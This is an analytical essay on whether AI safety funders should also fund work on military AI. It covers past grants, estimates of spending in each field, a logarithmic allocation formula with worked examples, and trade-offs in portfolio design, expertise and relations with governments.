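| Open Philanthropy | 2022 | $5,149,398 over three years | AI policy and governance |
| Founders Pledge | 2023 | $100,000 | A study of whether an incidents agreement is feasible |
| Effektiv Spenden | 2023 | $100,000 | A workshop to test the draft |
| Open Philanthropy | 2025 | $8,324,325 over three years | AI policy and governance |

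Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funded the Open Philanthropy grants. According to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI*, the 2021 grant brought together experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe to look for confidence-building measures. Open Philanthropy classed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, so the field's largest funder was already treating some military work as AI safety in 2021.

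Founders Pledge's representative agreed with the remark at the 2023 workshop that the day's discussion had outweighed all earlier work on such measures, but the remark was probably an exaggeration. Although few people were working on these measures, Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant had already paid for an 18-month working group on nearly the same subject at the same think tank.

It is harder to tell how much of the two largest grants went to military AI. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* and the Good Ventures page for the 2025 grant give only the general purpose. CNAS's own descriptions give more detail. CNAS (2022) announced a project with three lines of work: preventing catastrophic AI failures, improving how the Pentagon ensures its AI is safe, and governing the chips AI needs. By 2026 there were five, according to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence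 Security and Stability*. Safe military AI was still one, alongside dangerous capabilities, chips, Chinese decision-making and economic security.

If CNAS divided each grant equally among these lines of work, military safety received about $570,000 a year under the 2022 grant and $555,000 under the 2025 one, even though the total grant grew by more than 60 per cent. The real split could be quite different. CNAS's work on China also covers how AI could destabilise relations between the US and China, and counting that work as military safety would roughly double the 2025 figure.

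Other grants have been small and practical. Founders Pledge funded the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, which worked with OpenAI on a paper about confidence-building measures. Lerner says Founders Pledge mostly pays for conference rooms and refreshments at unofficial talks, and for professors' time away from teaching. Because this work costs so little, a funder could become one of the most important in the field with a few million dollars a year.

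Grant sizes are another obstacle. In its call, Coefficient Giving said it preferred to start with grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year and suggested that smaller projects look elsewhere. The Transformative AI Fund usually gives less than $150,000, which would suit a small study, but it started with only about $1 million for all its work.

### How much each field spends

The rows in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to about $540 million given to AI safety in 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. Many entries are best guesses. Some money is counted twice because one fund gives to another, and Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure includes only public grants. The table omits the Future of Life Institute and AI companies' and governments' own spending on safety.

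A comparison with climate philanthropy gives a similar total. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on reducing climate risk in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety in 2024. That implies they spent $450 million to $750 million on AI safety.

Spending on military AI is much harder to estimate. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* shows that the campaign spent about 480,000 Swiss francs between August and December 2025, its first five months as an independent association. At that pace it would spend about 1.15 million francs a year, or roughly $1.4 million. The campaign's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records $232,280 in grants to member groups over ten months, for national work in 26 countries as well as regional and thematic projects. That is less than $9,000 per country, enough for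 only very small projects.

The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* show that it spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities. The accounts don't list spending on military AI separately. If 5 per cent of the total went to military AI, that would be $2.3 million, more than Stop Killer Robots would spend in a year.

Stop Killer Robots and CNAS's possible share come to about $2 million to $2.5 million a year. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, universities and other think tanks also work on the subject, usually as part of a wider programme. A total of $5 million to $30 million seems plausible, though this guess could be wrong by a factor of two or more. If it is right, AI safety received roughly 20 to 100 times as much funding in 2025 as civil-society work on military AI, and the ratio is probably growing.

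A funder who counted protective work inside armed forces would get a very different answer. The Pentagon employs lawyers and test engineers whose work can prevent accidents, and their budgets are probably much larger than the campaigners'. But the Pentagon has cut its civilian protection staff, so outsiders can't rely on that work to continue.

Some parts of the subject are also more neglected than others. Founders Pledge argues that strategic work lacks trained people as well as money, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the effects of AI on military decision-making understudied. Humanitarian groups were slow to address targeting software because their treaty campaign focused on weapons that attack without human approval. In 2025 Stop Killer Robots widened its mandate to include decision-support systems, so this area may be becoming less neglected.

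### A formula for dividing the money

Extra money usually does less good as a field grows, because donors tend to fund the best projects first. One way to represent this is to measure the benefit by the logarithm of total spending. Suppose a funder gives AI safety's usual work a weight of 9 and military AI a weight of 1:

total benefit = 9 × ln(all spending on usual AI safety) + 1 × ln(all spending on military AI)

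"All spending" includes money from other donors. An extra dollar for AI safety adds a benefit of 9 divided by the amount already spent there, and an extra dollar for military AI adds 1 divided by the amount already spent there. The funder should move money towards whichever adds more until the two benefits are equal, which happens when AI safety receives nine times as much as military AI. Each cause's share of all spending should therefore equal its share of the weights.

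Suppose the funder has a budget of 100, while others spend 50 on AI safety and 2 on military AI. The total is 152, and military AI should get a tenth of it, or 15.2. Others already provide 2, so the funder gives 13.2 to military AI and the remaining 86.8 to AI safety.

Suppose a funder has 100 to spend and thinks military AI should get 10% of all spending on AI safety and military AI. If others spend 10 on AI safety and 40 on military AI, the total is 150 and military AI should get 15. It already gets 40, and the funder can't redirect other people's money. The funder should therefore give all 100 to AI safety, even though it values work on military AI.

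This is the usual test of importance, tractability and neglectedness in another form. The weight combines importance and tractability, since it measures how much good comes from raising spending by a given percentage. Dividing by the money already spent accounts for neglectedness.

In this example, a funder has $100 million, while other funders spend $450 million on AI safety and either $10 million or $30 million on military AI. These figures are roughly based on the 2025 estimates.

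| Weight on military AI | Grant if others spend $10 million | Grant if others spend $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $46 million | $28 million |
| 5% | $18 million | Nothing |
| 1% | Nothing | Nothing |

At a weight of 5 per cent, the uncertainty about existing spending can change the answer from $18 million to nothing. A survey of what human rights groups, universities and think tanks spend on military AI would be cheap and could be worth paying for before any large commitment.

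Growth in AI safety funding also changes the result. If others spent $1.7 billion on AI safety and still only $10 million on military AI, the formula would give military AI about $8 million even at a weight of 1 per cent. Someone who accepted excluding military AI in 2025 might therefore have reason to reconsider in 2026, even if their view of its importance hadn't changed.

### How far to trust the formula

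The weights are unmeasured judgements, and the allocation depends heavily on them. If a funder used the earlier ratio of 160 to 1 for extinction against a war that kills a million people, and thought both equally tractable, military AI would get less than 1 per cent of the weight and no money in any of the cases in the table. With the ratio of 11 to 1 for a very large war, it would get about $37 million if others spent $10 million.

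The logarithm is an assumption too. It implies that doubling a field's budget always does the same amount of good, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. It also makes the first dollar in an empty field infinitely valuable, which can't be right, because one dollar is too little to hire anyone. Other curves are just as easy to write down, and they give very different answers in the example where the budget is 100, the weights are 9 to 1, and others spend 50 and 2.

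| How benefit depends on total spending | Military AI's share of the 100 |
|---|---|
| In proportion to spending | 0 |
| Square root of spending | 0 |
| Logarithm of spending | 13.2 |
| Approaches a ceiling (a constant minus 1 ÷ spending) | 36 |

With the square root, the ideal ratio is 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, so military AI should have only 1.9 in total, less than the 2 that others already provide. With a ceiling, the ideal ratio is 3 to 1, so military AI should have 38. A funder who believes a few key studies would solve most of what research can solve should use a curve that flattens early. Someone who thinks military AI needs a large, permanent community of experts should expect returns to fall more slowly.

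Even a good estimate of the ideal total can be a poor plan for one year, because a field that spends $10 million can't sensibly absorb another $46 million within months, especially if it lacks trained people. Funders could also overshoot if they act separately. If two funders with $100 million each followed the first row of the table, military AI would receive $92 million on top of the existing $10 million. The total of $102 million would be about one and a half times the $66 million that the formula recommends for their combined budgets.

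The formula is most useful as a check on consistency. A funder who says military AI deserves a tenth of the effort but gives it nothing is consistent only if they think others already spend enough, good projects don't exist, or the work belongs in someone else's budget.

### Four ways to organise a portfolio

A funder can leave military AI out, include it only where it raises larger risks, give it a fixed share, or pay for it through a separate fund. The choice could affect projects such as one that checks target lists for schools and clinics, one that brings American and Chinese officers together to discuss naval drones, and one that tests whether a language model gives the same advice when asked the same question twice.

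| Arrangement | Checking target lists | Talks on naval drones | Testing a model's consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | No | No | Only if civilian uses justify it |
| Inclusion where larger risks rise | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed share | Yes, if it beats other military projects | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, from either part of the budget |
| Separate fund | Yes, if its remit covers civilians | Yes, if its remit covers escalation | Yes, perhaps with an AI safety fund |

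Exclusion is the easiest option to apply and gives applicants a quick answer, but it can turn away projects that are good by the funder's own standards, such as the talks on naval drones. Conditional inclusion avoids that mistake and is closest to what Coefficient Giving and EA Funds do now. But it rewards applicants for exaggerating their work's link to catastrophe. A group that wants to protect clinics might describe its work as preparation for controlling superintelligent AI, and the funder would then choose it for a benefit it may not deliver.

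A fixed share lets such a group give its actual reasons for the work, because grant-makers compare projects on targeting errors with one another rather than with research on extinction. However, a share fixed in advance does not reflect what others spend, and staff may feel obliged to spend all of it, even on weak projects. A maximum, reviewed every year or two, is better than a quota, with unspent money returning to the main budget.

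A separate fund can hire people who know armed forces and attract donors who would never give to AI safety, but it costs more to run. If two specialists and their expenses came to $500,000 a year, they would use a quarter of a $2 million fund but only 2.5 per cent of a $20 million one. A separate fund therefore makes sense only if it can raise enough money or share staff with a larger organisation.

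### Focus and expertise

The main harm from losing focus may be lost staff time. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving employee writes that a new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that hiring one fewer usually delays that money by another year. That is about $600,000 a week. If a $100,000 military grant took two weeks to investigate because nobody on the team knew the subject, it could delay $1.2 million of other grants.

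A commenter on the post doubted the shortage, naming five AI safety organisations that could each absorb another $10 million and pointing out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund moves millions of dollars with temporary evaluators. The employee replied that much of Coefficient Giving's work is now finding gaps and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far longer than judging applications. In military AI, a funder could hire a retired officer and a humanitarian lawyer for a month to judge existing proposals, but would need someone permanent to create a new organisation that tests targeting software.

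The argument from focus gets weaker if money stops being scarce. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, a writer on philanthropy, that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. EA Funds expects a shortage of organisations rather than money. In that case, funding a military project would take little away from AI safety research, as long as different people evaluated the two.

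Military expertise is scarce in AI safety, but AI expertise is also scarce among people who work on weapons. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc* (2025) describes a two-year grant to train mid-career specialists. The grant's rationale is that most nuclear experts outside government lack the technical knowledge to judge how AI will affect deterrence and arms control. This shortage is a good reason for an AI safety funder to contribute even if someone else leads. Its staff may not know how a headquarters plans a strike, but they know people who can explain why a language model gives confident wrong answers. A peace foundation may not have those contacts.

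A funder who doesn't understand how officers work could do harm, for example by paying for a warning system that produces hundreds of false alerts a day, which crews would learn to ignore. A small fund without military advisers is therefore right to refuse such projects, though it can refer them to a funder that has such advisers.

### Governments and the public

AI safety groups often need governments' help when they brief officials, advise on rules for AI companies and ask for access to information. A defence ministry might be less helpful if a group's funder also paid for a campaign against the ministry's weapons. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that a public quarrel can have serious consequences.

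Some military work avoids that problem. At the CNAS workshop, which AI safety donors funded, American officials and officers willingly discussed limits on their own drones. Officials are likely to welcome research that prevents accidents and to resist investigations of unlawful strikes. If AI safety funders avoid everything that might annoy a government, they will tend to fund accident research and leave out the investigations, regardless of how many lives are at stake.

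A separate fund could reduce this conflict. Coefficient Giving observes that the source of money matters more in policy work than in delivering services. European groups benefit from recognisably European funders, for example, and many grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any one source. A campaign on civilian deaths may likewise be more convincing with money from human rights donors than from people who also finance AI policy in Washington. A separate fund would also make groups less dependent on one funder. Stop Killer Robots received most of its income in 2025 through one Swiss foundation, and a single donor supplied 99 per cent of the Future of Life Institute's revenue, so either could shrink quickly if one funder withdrew.

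Some funders have a conflict of interest. The OpenAI Foundation expects to give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, but it owns a large stake in OpenAI, which sells to the Pentagon. That stake gives the foundation a stronger duty than most funders have to address harm from military use, but the public would have good reason to doubt a study of OpenAI's military products if the foundation had chosen the researchers. The foundation could give the money for such studies to an independent fund and have no say in the grants.

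Public trust also gives funders a reason to include military AI. People who hear that AI safety is about preventing AI from killing people may find it odd if the field ignores software that already helps armies choose whom to kill. That could make them less willing to believe warnings about future systems. This effect is plausible but hard to measure. Stop Killer Robots grew to 301 member organisations in 76 countries by the end of 2025, which shows wide interest in the subject but doesn't show that AI safety groups would gain trust by joining in. A grant made for appearances might even reduce trust in them.

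### Work that serves both aims

Reliability testing is the best candidate for shared funding. A method that shows when a model is likely to be wrong could help an officer reviewing targets, a commander receiving a missile warning, and a company deciding whether its model is safe to release. Open Philanthropy's essay lists "high assurance" in advanced AI, meaning strong grounds for confidence that a system will work as intended, among the few goals the funder had come to think worth supporting.

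However, a project that serves both goals can go unfunded when the budgets are separate. Suppose an AI safety fund and a military AI fund each require 10 units of benefit per $100,000, and a $500,000 testing project would produce 35 units for AI safety and 25 for civilians in war. The project would produce 60 units in total, more than the 50 required, but a fund that counted only its own benefits would reject it. The two funds could solve this by agreeing to count all the benefits of such projects and split the cost in proportion to the benefits each fund receives. The AI safety fund would then pay about $292,000 and the military AI fund about $208,000.

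Better testing could also do harm, because an army that trusts its software more may use it for more strikes. Open Philanthropy uses the term "sign uncertainty" for doubt about whether reaching a goal would be good or bad. In an example from its essay, a $1 million grant with a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, is worth 40 units. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that the grant causes 100 units of harm, its value falls to 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000 instead of $25,000.

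A funder can reduce that danger through the terms of the grant. It could fund tests with public results, or tools that remove doubtful targets from a list, on the condition that the army keeps its minimum review times when the software improves. If the army refuses, the funder can test the civilian version of the model instead and publish where it fails.
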